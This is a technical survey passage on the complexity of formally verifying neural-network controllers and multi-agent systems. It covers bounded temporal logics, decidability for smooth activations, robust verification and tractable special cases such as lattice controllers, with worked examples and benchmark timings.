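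Deciding whether an unsafe state is reachable within k steps stays in NP, however many branches the tree has, because the certificate for a fixed horizon only needs the environment's responses added to it. With three possible responses and 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion runs, but 40 bits are enough to specify one. Once the responses are fixed, only one function applies at each step, and the check is a single linear program as before. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that verifying AGᵏ safe is coNP-complete. The lower bound comes from a single step through the network.

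The argument can also work when the environment has infinitely many possible responses. If a slope can add any amount between 0 and 1 m/s, the linear program gets one more real variable per step, with two inequalities to keep it in that range.

With a single starting state, the problem is P-complete if the environment has no choices and NP-complete if it can choose between two responses at each step. Hardness follows by a reduction from 3-SAT. The environment writes a truth value for each variable into the state, one at a time, and the controller then counts the satisfied clauses. Some run reaches the full count exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

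### Alternating quantifiers

This construction becomes more powerful when the specification mixes E and A. Akintunde and colleagues use it to prove that bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard by reduction from quantified Boolean formulas. For example, the formula "for every p there is a q such that (p or q) and (not-p or not-q)" is true because q can always be the opposite of p.

The state has one coordinate per variable, which starts at −1 for "not set yet", and one more coordinate for the number of satisfied clauses. In each step the controller finds the first variable that is still at −1 and outputs a 1 in its place. The environment responds by adding either 1 or 2 to that variable, which makes it 0 or 1. After all the variables have values, the controller evaluates the clauses with gadgets like those in the one-step proof, and the next step stores the count. For the example, the tree has four branches:

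| p | q | Satisfied clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The specification has the same quantifiers as the formula, with A for "for every" and E for "there is". AX EX AX (count > 1½) is true because for each value of p, some value of q satisfies both clauses. The last AX allows one more step for the controller to store the count. If the first two quantifiers are swapped, the result, EX AX AX (count > 1½), is false because no single value of p satisfies both clauses for every value of q.

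The specification printed in the journal version has one operator per variable, so it ends one step before the count is available. It also tests the count with an equals sign, which bounded CTL does not allow. The version above adds an operator and uses a strict inequality to fix these two errors.

A short certificate no longer seems possible, because confirming a formula that begins with "for every p there is a q" requires a suitable q for each p. With many quantifier alternations, the list of these values becomes exponentially long.

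### The exponential encoding

The upper bound comes from a mixed-integer linear program that describes the relevant part of the tree. The program searches for a starting state that violates the specification, so Akintunde and colleagues first negate the formula, which turns every A into an E and vice versa.

For EX in the negated formula, only one successor has to satisfy the remaining formula, so the program uses binary variables to choose one of the b responses and contains one copy of that formula. For AX, all b successors have to satisfy it, so the program contains b copies, each with its own state variables. With k nested AX operators, the number of copies multiplies by b at every level, and the program's size grows like k·bᵏ times the size of the system. With three responses and ten nested operators, the last level alone has 59,049 copies.

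Deciding whether a mixed-integer program has a solution is in NP relative to the program's size. Since the program here can be exponentially large, finding a violation is in NExpTime, and verification is in coNExpTime, the class of problems whose complements are in NExpTime. Specifications that use only A avoid this growth because their negations contain only EX, so the program's size is proportional to k·b.

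### One starting state needs little memory

The gap between PSPACE and coNExpTime is wide, but a depth-first search of the tree closes it for a single starting state. To evaluate AXφ at a state, the algorithm computes the first successor, evaluates φ there, erases everything from that evaluation except the answer, and moves on to the next successor. It returns "false" as soon as φ fails at one successor. For EXφ, it returns "true" as soon as φ holds at one.

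The algorithm stores only the states on the current branch and which response to try next at each one. With three responses and 20 steps, it may visit billions of states, but it never holds more than 21 at once. When k is written in unary, each state is also short enough to store, so the problem is in PSPACE. The hardness proof also uses a single starting state, so this version is PSPACE-complete.

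### A region of starting states

A region contains infinitely many starting states, so the search can't try them all. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, also from 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues point out that if every violated specification had a violating starting state with a description of polynomial length, an algorithm could try all states with descriptions that short, one by one, and the problem would be PSPACE-complete. They leave open whether such a state always exists. The 2021 journal version repeats the 2020 bounds, and no later paper appears to have improved them.

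The answer seems to be yes, by an argument much like the one for decision trees in the previous section. For any starting state that violates the specification, we can record the activation pattern and the environment's mode at every node of its tree. With these fixed, the state at each node is an affine function of the starting state. The function's coefficients have polynomially many digits, because no node is more than k steps from the start. Every recorded condition is therefore a short linear inequality in the d coordinates of the starting state.

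There may be exponentially many of these inequalities. But by a standard theorem, if a system of linear inequalities in d variables has a solution, it has one whose length depends only on d and on the length of the individual inequalities, however many there are. This solution is a starting state with the same patterns throughout its tree, so it violates the specification too. (Modes with strict boundaries need the extra variable z from the one-step proof.)

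The vehicle example shows why the number of inequalities doesn't matter. Suppose the vehicle may start at any speed v₀ from 20 to 28 m/s, and the specification is EX³ safe. A violating start has to make all eight runs unsafe at step 3. Each run contributes two inequalities, one for position and one for speed, so the single unknown v₀ must satisfy sixteen. The strictest, from the run on a flat road, is v₀/8 + 8.75 ≥ 12, or v₀ ≥ 26. This inequality alone determines the shortest violating start, 26 m/s. With 20 steps there would be about two million inequalities, but v₀ would still be the only unknown.

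Since this argument has not been through peer review, the table keeps it apart from the bound that Akintunde and colleagues prove:

| Question, with k in unary | One starting state | A region of starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system reach a bad state within k steps? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does a bounded CTL formula hold? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard and in coNExpTime; PSPACE-complete if the argument above is right |

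### Collision avoidance with an unpredictable pilot

Akintunde and colleagues tested their method on VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises a pilot once per second to climb, descend or keep the current course. It consists of nine ReLU networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next. The pilot chooses how hard to accelerate, but the model includes only three options, evenly spaced over the permitted range, so the check can miss a run that needs an acceleration between them.

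Another aircraft flies level, 129 to 133 feet below, while the pilot's own aircraft descends towards it. The specification AXᵏ(h > 100 ∨ h < −100) requires the vertical separation h to exceed 100 feet after k seconds, whatever the pilot does. They compared the single program with a method that creates a separate program for each of the 3ᵏ sequences of accelerations and solves these either one after another or on eight parallel processes. These are the times from 2020 for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, which turned out to be safe at every step:

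| Seconds ahead | Separate programs | In parallel | One after another | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 s | 26.1 s | 23.3 s |
| 4 | 81 | 39.6 s | 109.9 s | Over 2 hours |
| 5 | 243 | 145.6 s | 433.5 s | Over 2 hours |
| 6 | 729 | 797.4 s | 2,174 s | Over 2 hours |

Eight processes made the six-second check only 2.7 times faster. The tool found real violations for steeper descents. When the aircraft started by descending at 28.5 feet per second, it was too close for four steps before it recovered. The tool usually found such violations in a few seconds, since one program with a solution is enough to prove a violation.

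In the journal version the ranking is reversed. The single program took 0.18 seconds to check six seconds ahead, where it had previously run out of time, and 0.48 seconds to check ten seconds ahead. Both versions of the other method needed about 170 seconds to check ten seconds ahead. A faster computer and a newer solver account for little of this. The main change was a careful calculation of bounds on every variable, which often showed that only one or two of the nine networks could be active, so the program could leave out the rest. The bounds also ruled out all the separate programs before any reached the solver, so the parallel processes had no programs to solve, but the tool still had to go through the sequences.

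Initial states near the boundary between safe and unsafe remained hard to verify. For a descent rate of 39.5 feet per second, checking ten seconds ahead took the single program 1,302 seconds, the sequential method 1,855 and the parallel method 1,109. At 43.5 feet per second, all three exceeded the one-hour limit.

A second test in the journal version favored the separate programs. An agent crosses a slippery 3 × 3 grid with two holes, and each move may take it in the chosen direction or to either side of it. Proving that it avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the single program and about 10 seconds with the separate ones. There is only one starting tile, so the second method can compute each later state exactly, much as the depth-first search does. The single program has to use bounds that cover three possible tiles at once, and these become very loose. The agent always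 avoided the holes, but it couldn't guarantee reaching the goal at any particular step up to the tenth. (The grid has only nine states, so an ordinary model checker could settle even the unbounded questions after running the network on each tile.)

All the specifications in both tests use only A, so they belong to the coNP part of the logic. Neither test measures solving times for formulas that alternate between A and E.

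### Several agents

Alternation arises when several agents pursue different aims. In their paper on strategic abilities, Akintunde and colleagues consider agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and choose actions with an ordinary program. They write specifications in a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, in which ⟨⟨G⟩⟩Xᵏφ means that the group G can make φ true at step k, whatever the other agents do. A dual operator means that G cannot prevent φ.

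Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and each must either climb or descend. They are safe only if they do different things, which is the same condition as in the formula about p and q. If the first aircraft must choose without knowing the other's choice, it can't guarantee safety. If it knows the other's choice, it can guarantee safety by doing the opposite. In the logic, the first case has the order "some action of the first aircraft, every action of the second", and the second case has the reverse order.

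The problem is PSPACE-hard and in coNExpTime, the same bounds as for bounded CTL. The lower bound holds because CTL is a special case. The encoding for the upper bound grows faster, because ten agents with two options each have 1,024 joint actions per step. Depth-first search can go through the joint actions one at a time, so the PSPACE argument also applies here, both for a region and for one starting state.

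This depends on how the paper defines a strategy. A strategy may allow several actions in the same situation, and the agent makes a new choice on each visit, so the search can treat every branch separately. If agents had to act the same way whenever they perceived the same thing, a choice on one branch would restrict the choices on others.

Akintunde and colleagues also leave open whether plain safety is coNP-complete when the number of agents is part of the input, because their encoding lists every joint action. But a certificate only has to list the joint actions on one run that violates safety, so the coNP bound holds here too.

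Their experiment puts a VerticalCAS system in each of two aircraft, with larger networks and two accelerations per pilot. They tested, from four starting heights, whether one pilot has a strategy for safe separation after k seconds. At two of the heights, solving the single program took at most ten seconds for every horizon up to five seconds. At the other two, a three-second horizon took 303 and 994 seconds, and a four-second horizon exceeded the one-hour limit. The separate programs could not be solved for horizons longer than three seconds at any height.

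Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), ask whether a bounded CTL property holds for every number of identical agents. Their agents can observe which actions occurred in a step, but not which or how many agents performed them. This restriction lets them reduce the question to systems with a bounded number of agents, which existing tools can check.

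Linear temporal logic (LTL) avoids alternation because its formulas describe single runs, and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies LTL to several agents with memory, in environments that may have infinitely many possible responses. It proves that verification is decidable for bounded formulas and undecidable for unbounded ones. One bad run refutes an LTL formula, so the certificate for unsafe runs also works here for ReLU agents and piecewise-affine environments. Verifying bounded LTL for these systems is therefore in coNP when step numbers are written in unary, even with many agents and many possible responses.

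## Smooth activations and nonlinear plants

Many controllers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and tanh is a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. Activation patterns don't work as certificates for these networks. A ReLU is linear once we know whether it is on, but a sigmoid is curved on every interval, so no finite list of cases turns y = σ(s) into linear constraints.

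The input does not work as a certificate either. If the target is σ(x) = 2/3, the only suitable input is x = ln 2 = 0.693147…, which has infinitely many digits. Even a short input such as x = 1 gives an output with infinitely many digits. Computing enough of them shows which side of a threshold the output is on, unless it equals the threshold exactly. For networks with several layers, no known theorem bounds the number of digits needed.

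### Tarski's problem

Nobody knows whether an algorithm for exact verification exists. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) connect this to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "not", "for all" and "there is". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements may also contain the exponential function, and the question remains open.

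Isac and colleagues consider networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a rarer function defined as ln(1 + max(0, x)). They prove that one-step verification of these networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One direction is simple because the constraint y = σ(s) is equivalent to (eˢ + 1)·y = eˢ, so Tarski's algorithm, if it exists, can verify the network. *Verisig* (2018) uses this translation to show that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture, from number theory, is roughly that exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations except those that follow from eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ·eᵇ.

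For the other direction, a network has to express products of two variables, although a neuron can only multiply by fixed weights. Logarithms turn products into sums, and for x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

For x = ½ the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which sum to −0.6931, the logarithm of ½. One obtains σ⁻¹(x) by giving the network an additional input a and requiring σ(a) = x in the specification.

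Verification only involves deciding whether a suitable input exists, while Tarski's statements can alternate between "for all" and "there is". Isac and colleagues handle this difference with a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, which shows that deciding "there is" statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) is enough to decide all of Tarski's statements.

They leave it to future work to remove NLReLU from the proof. It seems that sigmoids and linear neurons are enough. If σ(a) = u and σ(b) = 2/3, then

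σ(a + b) = 2u/(1 + u) = 2 − 2/(1 + u),

so sigmoids can express the reciprocal of 1 + u. The identity 1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t² + t) then gives squares, and xy = ½·((x + y)² − x² − y²) gives products, at least for numbers in a bounded range. Writing every real number as a fraction of two bounded numbers covers the rest, because the exponent 1/(1 + x²) is never above 1. The same would hold for tanh, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. This argument has not been through peer review, but *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves a similar result for training. Deciding whether a sigmoid network can fit given data is possible exactly if "there is" statements with exponentials are decidable.

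### Polynomials and other activations

Wurm classifies other activations using the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problems that reduce to it in polynomial time form the class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

If neurons can square their inputs, the formula for xy above lets a network compute any polynomial, so verification is ∃ℝ-hard. It is also in ∃ℝ, because a network of such neurons can be written as a system of polynomial equations. Wurm proves that verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation.

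| Activation | Exact verification of one pass |
|---|---|
| Linear | In P |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | NP-complete |
| x² or any other nonlinear polynomial | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Exponential function, arctan, Gaussian, ELU | ∃ℝ-hard |

ELU equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. Wurm gives no matching upper bound for the last row. He also proves that verification is NP-hard for almost every activation that is nonlinear and continuous on some interval, so replacing ReLUs with a smooth function does not make the exact problem easy.

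### Robust verification

The difficulty in the exact problem comes partly from outputs that lie on the edge of the target or extremely close to it. Robust verification avoids these cases by allowing a tolerance δ. Bournez and colleagues define it as follows:

- The answer must be yes if some permitted input gives an output within δ of the target.
- The answer must be no if every permitted input gives an output more than 2δ from the target.
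- In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

Take a network with one sigmoid, y = σ(x), whose input lies between 0 and 1. Its largest output is σ(1) ≈ 0.731. With δ = 0.05, four possible targets give these results:

| Target | Distance from the nearest output | Exact answer | Robust answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0.70 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| y ≥ 0.75 | 0.019 | No | Yes |
| y ≥ 0.80 | 0.069 | No | Either |
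| y ≥ 0.85 | 0.119 | No | No |

If the target is a set of unsafe outputs, a "no" proves that the network is safe, while a "yes" may be a false alarm.

The range between δ and 2δ is essential. Isac and colleagues describe the approximate problem as deciding whether the largest output is at least −ε instead of at least 0. Taken literally, this is another exact problem with a different threshold. They cite a proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska that the approximate problem is NP-complete, but Sälzer and Lange found an error in its hardness argument. Isac and colleagues themselves reduce every specification built from linear inequalities to the question of whether one output can be at least 0.

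Because of the gap, an input can again serve as a certificate. If some input gives an output within δ of the target, then a nearby input with polynomially many digits does too, up to a small error. The verifier computes the output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is at most 1.5δ from the target. The computed distance is at most 1.25δ in a yes case and more than 1.75δ in a no case. Robust verification is therefore in NP for every activation that an algorithm can evaluate to n digits in polynomial time and whose slope has a computable bound.

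### Imitating a ReLU

Bournez and colleagues state that robust verification is NP-complete even for networks of width 6, with tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus and most other smooth activations. The same holds for loops with a horizon T written in unary. To prove hardness, they take a ReLU network of width 4 that changes one coordinate per layer and replace each layer with a few layers of smooth neurons. In each new layer, four of the six neurons copy the coordinates and the other two approximate the ReLU.

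Copying works because a smooth function looks straight under sufficient magnification. Near 0, the sigmoid is almost ½ + s/4, so

(4/h)·(σ(hx) − ½)

is close to x when h is small. For x = 1 and h = 0.1 it gives 0.9992.

Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is the easiest activation to use for imitating a ReLU, since it resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. Rescaling it to ln(1 + eᵏˣ)/k sharpens the corner and keeps the error to at most 0.7/k. Sigmoid networks can use x·σ(kx), which is close to x for positive x and close to 0 for negative x, and build the product from squares. In both cases, halving the error adds only a few digits to the weights, so a polynomial-size network can achieve an exponentially small error.

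This accuracy is necessary because each step of the tape simulation multiplies errors by 4. The number of binary digits needed therefore grows in proportion to T, which is manageable. A run of 100 steps needs about 200 digits.

The proof must also start from a ReLU problem with a gap, since imitation errors could otherwise change the answer. Bournez and colleagues take this gap from their flag construction, which does not yet guarantee one for a region of starting states (see the section on binary horizons). Their companion paper has a width-4 network with a gap, but someone would still have to check that it can be written with one changed coordinate per layer. If the width is unrestricted, the hardness result doesn't depend on either construction, because the single-layer network of Sälzer and Lange already has a gap and smooth neurons can imitate it.

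The reduction would no longer take polynomial time if the horizon were written in binary. With T = 2²⁰, for example, the imitation would need weights of about two million digits. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether robust reachability is NEXP-hard for binary horizons.

The problem is in NEXP, since an exponential-time verifier has time to compute with exponentially many digits, and it is PSPACE-hard if the width is unrestricted. The hardness proof adapts the machine simulation from the section on finite precision, in which state variables are always 0 or 1, by replacing the gate ReLU(x + y + z − 2) with the sigmoid gate σ(40·(x + y + z − 2.5)). The sigmoid gate returns a value extremely close to 0 or 1 even if its inputs are slightly off, so errors don't accumulate, however long the run. The NEXP-hardness proof instead stores a tape in the digits of one number, where errors can't be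 corrected this way.

### Plants with products and sines

The plant can make the problem hard in the same ways. Air resistance, for example, slows a vehicle by an amount proportional to v², so the next state is a polynomial in the old one. One-step reachability with a ReLU controller and a polynomial plant is ∃ℝ-complete. It is ∃ℝ-hard because the plant can compute the polynomials of a given system of equations without using the controller's output, and the target can be the set of states where they are all 0. It is in ∃ℝ because reachability can be written as a system of polynomial constraints, with an "or" for each ReLU.

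A suitable starting state may be far too long to write down. For example, the equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on determine a single state whose 41st coordinate has more than a trillion binary digits.

The result extends to T steps, with T written in unary, if each step has its own variables. Reachability is then ∃ℝ-complete instead of NP-complete. When T is written in binary, the polynomial system is exponentially large, so an algorithm can solve it in exponential space. The NEXP-hardness result for ReLU loops still applies, because a polynomial plant can return its control input.

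If the plant contains both products and sines and the starting region is unbounded, reachability is undecidable even for a single step. The sine function can be used to define π, as its only zero between 3 and 4, and then to define the integers, since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer. A reachability question can therefore encode whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, which no algorithm can decide in general. A pendulum's plant contains sines, but its angle and speed stay within known bounds, so this proof does not apply to it.

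Over an unlimited number of steps, one state variable is enough. Pascal Koiran and Cristopher Moore showed in 1999 that repeatedly applying a map given by a short formula with sines and cosines can simulate any Turing machine. Their maps with two variables simulate a machine step by step, and those with one variable take exponentially longer. The following formula shows how a smooth map can make a choice:

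f(x) = (x/2)·cos²(πx/2) + (3x + 1)·sin²(πx/2).

If x is even, the squared cosine is 1 and the squared sine is 0, so f halves x. If x is odd, f gives 3x + 1. Starting from 6, the loop runs through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. John Conway proved in 1972 that similar maps, which split the integers into more cases than odd and even, can carry out any computation.

If the plant is such a map, reachability is undecidable even if the controller always returns 0. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that reachability is also undecidable when the plant only passes on the controller's output. Simplifying just one of the two components therefore cannot make the problem decidable.

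### Continuous time

Most physical plants follow differential equations. The controller chooses an input, the plant moves continuously until the controller's next update, and computing that step requires solving the equation over the interval. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) cites a result that this can be PSPACE-complete even over one unit of time and with a right-hand side computable in polynomial time.

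Their own theorem shows that an algorithm can still give a guarantee if it is allowed a tolerance δ. The algorithm takes δ and a statement in which every variable has a bounded range, such as "at every time from 0 to 1, the state is safe". The statement may contain exponentials, sines and solutions of well-behaved differential equations. The algorithm always stops and reports either that the statement is true or that a version in which every inequality is stricter by δ is false. For a safety statement, the first answer proves that the system is safe, and the second means that it is unsafe or comes within δ of violating one of the inequalities.

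Suppose the state follows x′ = −x from x = 1 and is unsafe at 0.35 or below. By time 1 it has fallen to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, so up to then it stays safe with a margin of 0.018. With δ = 0.05, the stricter statement "x is always more than 0.40" is false, so both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. With δ = 0.01, the stricter statement becomes "x is always more than 0.36", which is true, so the algorithm has to confirm that the system is safe. An engineer can therefore keep reducing δ until the algorithm proves the system safe, but this never succeeds if the state only just touches the boundary.

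According to Gao and colleagues, the relaxed problem is NP-complete for "there is" statements with exponentials and sines. With differential equations it is PSPACE-complete, even for statements that alternate between "for all" and "there is". The problem becomes undecidable if either the bounded ranges or the tolerance is dropped, so the theorem covers a fixed time limit but not an unlimited horizon. *Verisig* applies the theorem to sigmoid controllers by translating the network into a system of differential equations with switches.

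### Neural differential equations

A neural differential equation has the form x′ = f(x, t), where a neural network computes f. Software solves it approximately in small time steps. Bournez and colleagues state that their results for ReLU loops carry over to these computed solutions in dimension 5. Deciding whether the computed solution reaches a target within T steps is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary. The problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unbounded.

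The proof uses splitting, a solution method that alternates between simpler equations, and a theorem that identifies each layer of a leaky ReLU network with one splitting step. Replacing ReLUs with leaky ReLUs adds the fifth dimension. The theorem applies only to layers with invertible weight matrices. Such layers never map two different states to the same one, but a machine that erases a symbol does, so the proof needs a repair.

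A simpler construction uses Euler's method with step size 1, which computes the next state as x + f(x). If f(x) = N(x) − x, the next state is N(x), so the computed solution follows the ReLU loop exactly. This construction needs only four dimensions, and f does not depend on time.

The exact solution of the same equation can behave differently. For example, if N(x) = 1 − x, the equation is x′ = 1 − 2x. Starting from 0, Euler's method with step size 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the exact solution rises towards ½ and never passes it. The target x ≥ ¾ is therefore reachable only in the Euler approximation.

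Bournez and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the discretized version. Exact solutions can simulate Turing machines if f is a polynomial or a discontinuous piecewise constant function. It is still open whether they can when f is continuous and piecewise affine, as it is for a ReLU network.

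## Restrictions that make verification easier

The hardness proofs so far all allow some quantity to grow without limit, such as the number of inputs, layers, steps or digits. Engineers control some of these quantities, so it is useful to know which limits make verification easier. With a linear plant, few state variables and a suitable controller architecture, one step of the control loop is easy to analyze even if the controller has many neurons.

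### Two-level lattice controllers

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) proves this for plants of the form Ax + Bu. A two-level lattice network computes N affine functions of the state, takes the minimum over each of M groups of these functions, and outputs the maximum of the M minimums. A controller with m outputs consists of m such networks side by side. ReLUs can compute minimums and maximums, so the controller is a ReLU network with a special layout.

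Suppose the vehicle approaching a bend can lose at most 6 m/s of speed per second. Its controller becomes

max(0, min(½v − 5, 6)),

which has three affine functions (0, ½v − 5 and 6) and two groups. The output depends only on how the three functions rank by size, and this ranking changes only where two of them are equal. That happens at v = 10 and v = 22, so these two lines divide the state space into three regions, each with a single affine formula.

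The algorithm for the exact set of states reachable in one step uses the same idea:

1. For each output and each pair of affine functions, write down the hyperplane on which the two are equal.
2. List all the regions into which these hyperplanes divide the state space, and keep those that overlap the starting set.
3. In each region, rank the functions to find the one that each output equals.
4. Insert these functions into Ax + Bu and compute the image of the region.
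5. Return the union of the images.

If the vehicle starts between 0 and 10 metres at 20 to 28 m/s, the line v = 22 splits the starting set in two. The new speed is ½v + 5 below the line and v − 6 above it. The reachable set is therefore a union of two polygons, one with speeds from 15 to 16 m/s and the other with speeds from 16 to 22 m/s.

The theorem says that, for a fixed number n of state variables, the reachable set is a union of at most about mⁿN²ⁿ/n! convex polytopes, and that the algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the controller. The count comes from geometry. N functions give N(N − 1)/2 pairs per output, and h hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most 1 + h + C(h, 2) + … + C(h, n) regions, where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For a controller with one output, the formula gives these limits:

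| Affine functions N | Regions with two state variables | Regions with four state variables |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 407 | 24,158 |
| 16 | 7,261 | 8,502,671 |
| 32 | 123,257 | about 2.5 billion |

The number of groups M does not affect these limits. Listing the regions takes up to about M·N²ⁿ⁺³ linear programs, where n is the number of state variables, so the exponent of N is 7 for two variables and 11 for four. Describing the image of each region by inequalities adds a much larger factor, (mN) to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹. Checking only whether a given target is reachable avoids this factor, because one linear program per region can test whether some state in the region lands in the target.

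Ferlez and Shoukry point out that every function a ReLU network computes also has a two-level lattice form, but this form can be far larger than the network. A network with 20 layers of two ReLUs each can compute a zigzag with 2²⁰ straight pieces, and the lattice form needs a separate affine function for each piece. The theorem therefore mainly helps designers who choose the lattice architecture from the start.

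### The guarantee over several steps

The theorem covers one step. To compute later steps exactly, the algorithm has to treat every polytope from the previous step as a new starting set. With eight affine functions and two state variables, the limit on the number of polytopes rises from 407 after one step to 165,649 after two and about 67 million after three. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of steps, but the exponent grows with that number.

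No algorithm can avoid this growth in general unless P equals NP. Bazille and colleagues proved NP-completeness for unary horizons using two-variable maps that are maximums of minimums. Lattice controllers of polynomial size can compute these maps, with a plant that returns its control input, so reachability within T steps is NP-complete for lattice controllers too.

For several steps, Ferlez and Shoukry instead enclose the reachable set in a box after each step and start the next step from that box. Their tool, L-TLLBox, splits the set into smaller cubes until the controller's output varies little on each. They tested it over three steps on 40 controllers with two inputs and one output, using random plants. L-TLLBox finished every problem, while NNV, a tool for general networks, finished 11 within the limit of four days per problem. On the largest network that both completed, L-TLLBox took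 25 seconds and NNV took about 139,000. On the problems that both completed, L-TLLBox's final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's.

The boxes can still become much too large, and the excess can depend on the controller, although Ferlez and Shoukry state that it depends only on the plant and the chosen accuracy. One example is the plant that maps (x, y) to (x + u, y), with the controller u = g·|x − y| and initial states on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The controller outputs 0 everywhere on the diagonal, so the state never moves. But the first box is the whole unit square, and the next step from its corner (1, 0) leads to x = 1 + g, so the error is proportional to the controller's gain g.

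### Why few inputs and few layers help

Lattice controllers are a special case of ReLU networks. Any ReLU network with L hidden layers of n ReLUs each divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᴸᵈ regions. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, so that layer creates at most about nᵈ regions. The layer's outputs are affine within each region, so the next layer's ReLUs also switch along hyperplanes and divide the region into at most about nᵈ smaller ones.

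*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists these regions layer by layer, using linear programs to discard empty ones and then to check the specification in each region that remains. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the number of inputs and the depth are fixed.

Each time step has the same effect as additional layers. Consider a controller with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs and a linear plant:

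| Steps | Regions with two state variables, at most | Regions with four state variables, at most | On/off patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 386 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 3,136 | 148,996 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 175,616 | 57,512,456 | 1,073,741,824 |

The number of regions can multiply at every step, even in a small loop. For example, the map 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. It has two straight pieces on this interval, four after two steps and eight after three. If two state variables each follow this map, there are 4, 16 and 64 regions after one, two and three steps.

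A problem with many regions can still be easy. A continuous map sends an interval to an interval, so with one state variable the reachable set after any number of steps is a single interval. Starting from the interval 0.3 to 0.4, the loop above reaches 0.6 to 0.8, then 0.4 to 0.8, then 0.4 to 1. Each new interval can be computed from the map's values at the previous interval's endpoints and at any breakpoints between them. One-variable loops with a short list of pieces are therefore easy to verify over a unary horizon. This method fails with two variables because the image of a convex polygon need not be convex.

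### Can the exponent be smaller?

An algorithm that takes nᵈ steps is polynomial for each fixed d, but slow even for moderate d. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, it takes 10³⁰ steps, while an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ·n² steps needs only about 10⁹. Parameterized complexity theory calls a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time is at most a fixed polynomial in n times a factor that depends only on d. Problems that are hard for the class W[1] probably have no such algorithm. W[2], W[3] and so on are larger classes whose hard problems are probably harder still.

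Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[L]-hard in the number of inputs for networks with L hidden layers, even when the question is only whether the output is ever positive. For a single hidden layer, the NP-hardness proof by Sälzer and Lange uses one input per logical variable. Froese and colleagues instead start from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k points that are all connected to one another, and use only about k inputs.

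Suppose the graph has two red points numbered 1 and 2, two green points numbered 4 and 8, and two blue points numbered 13 and 21. We want to know whether we can choose one point of each color so that all three are connected to each other. The network has one input per color, and its output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1, one at each point's number and one for each connection. If red 1 and green 4 are connected, for example, there is a spike where the red and green inputs add up to 5. The output reaches 6 if three such points exist, and is at most 5 otherwise. Froese and colleagues choose the numbers so that no two pairs have the same sum, because a shared sum could make an unconnected pair look connected.

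If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, so listing the regions is close to the best possible method. If the claimed refutation of the hypothesis is correct, this bound is no longer justified, but the W[L]-hardness remains. When the depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input, because one number can store many choices in its digits and successive layers can extract them one by one. This does not contradict the result for one-variable loops, since the intermediate layers pass on several numbers.

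### Narrow networks

Limiting the width helps much less than limiting the depth. In a network of width 1, each layer computes ReLU(ah + b) from a single number h. This function either never decreases or never increases, and the same holds for any chain of such functions. A network with L layers therefore has at most 2L + 2 straight pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. In their companion paper on fractal gadgets, Bournez and colleagues prove that verification also takes polynomial time for loops of width 1 with a unary horizon. But a controller of width 1 can respond only to one weighted sum of its sensor readings.

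The results for larger widths depend on which inputs are allowed. The valid codes are again the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3, here with a fixed number of digits:

| Width | Only valid codes as inputs | Any input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In P | In P |
| 2 | Open | Open |
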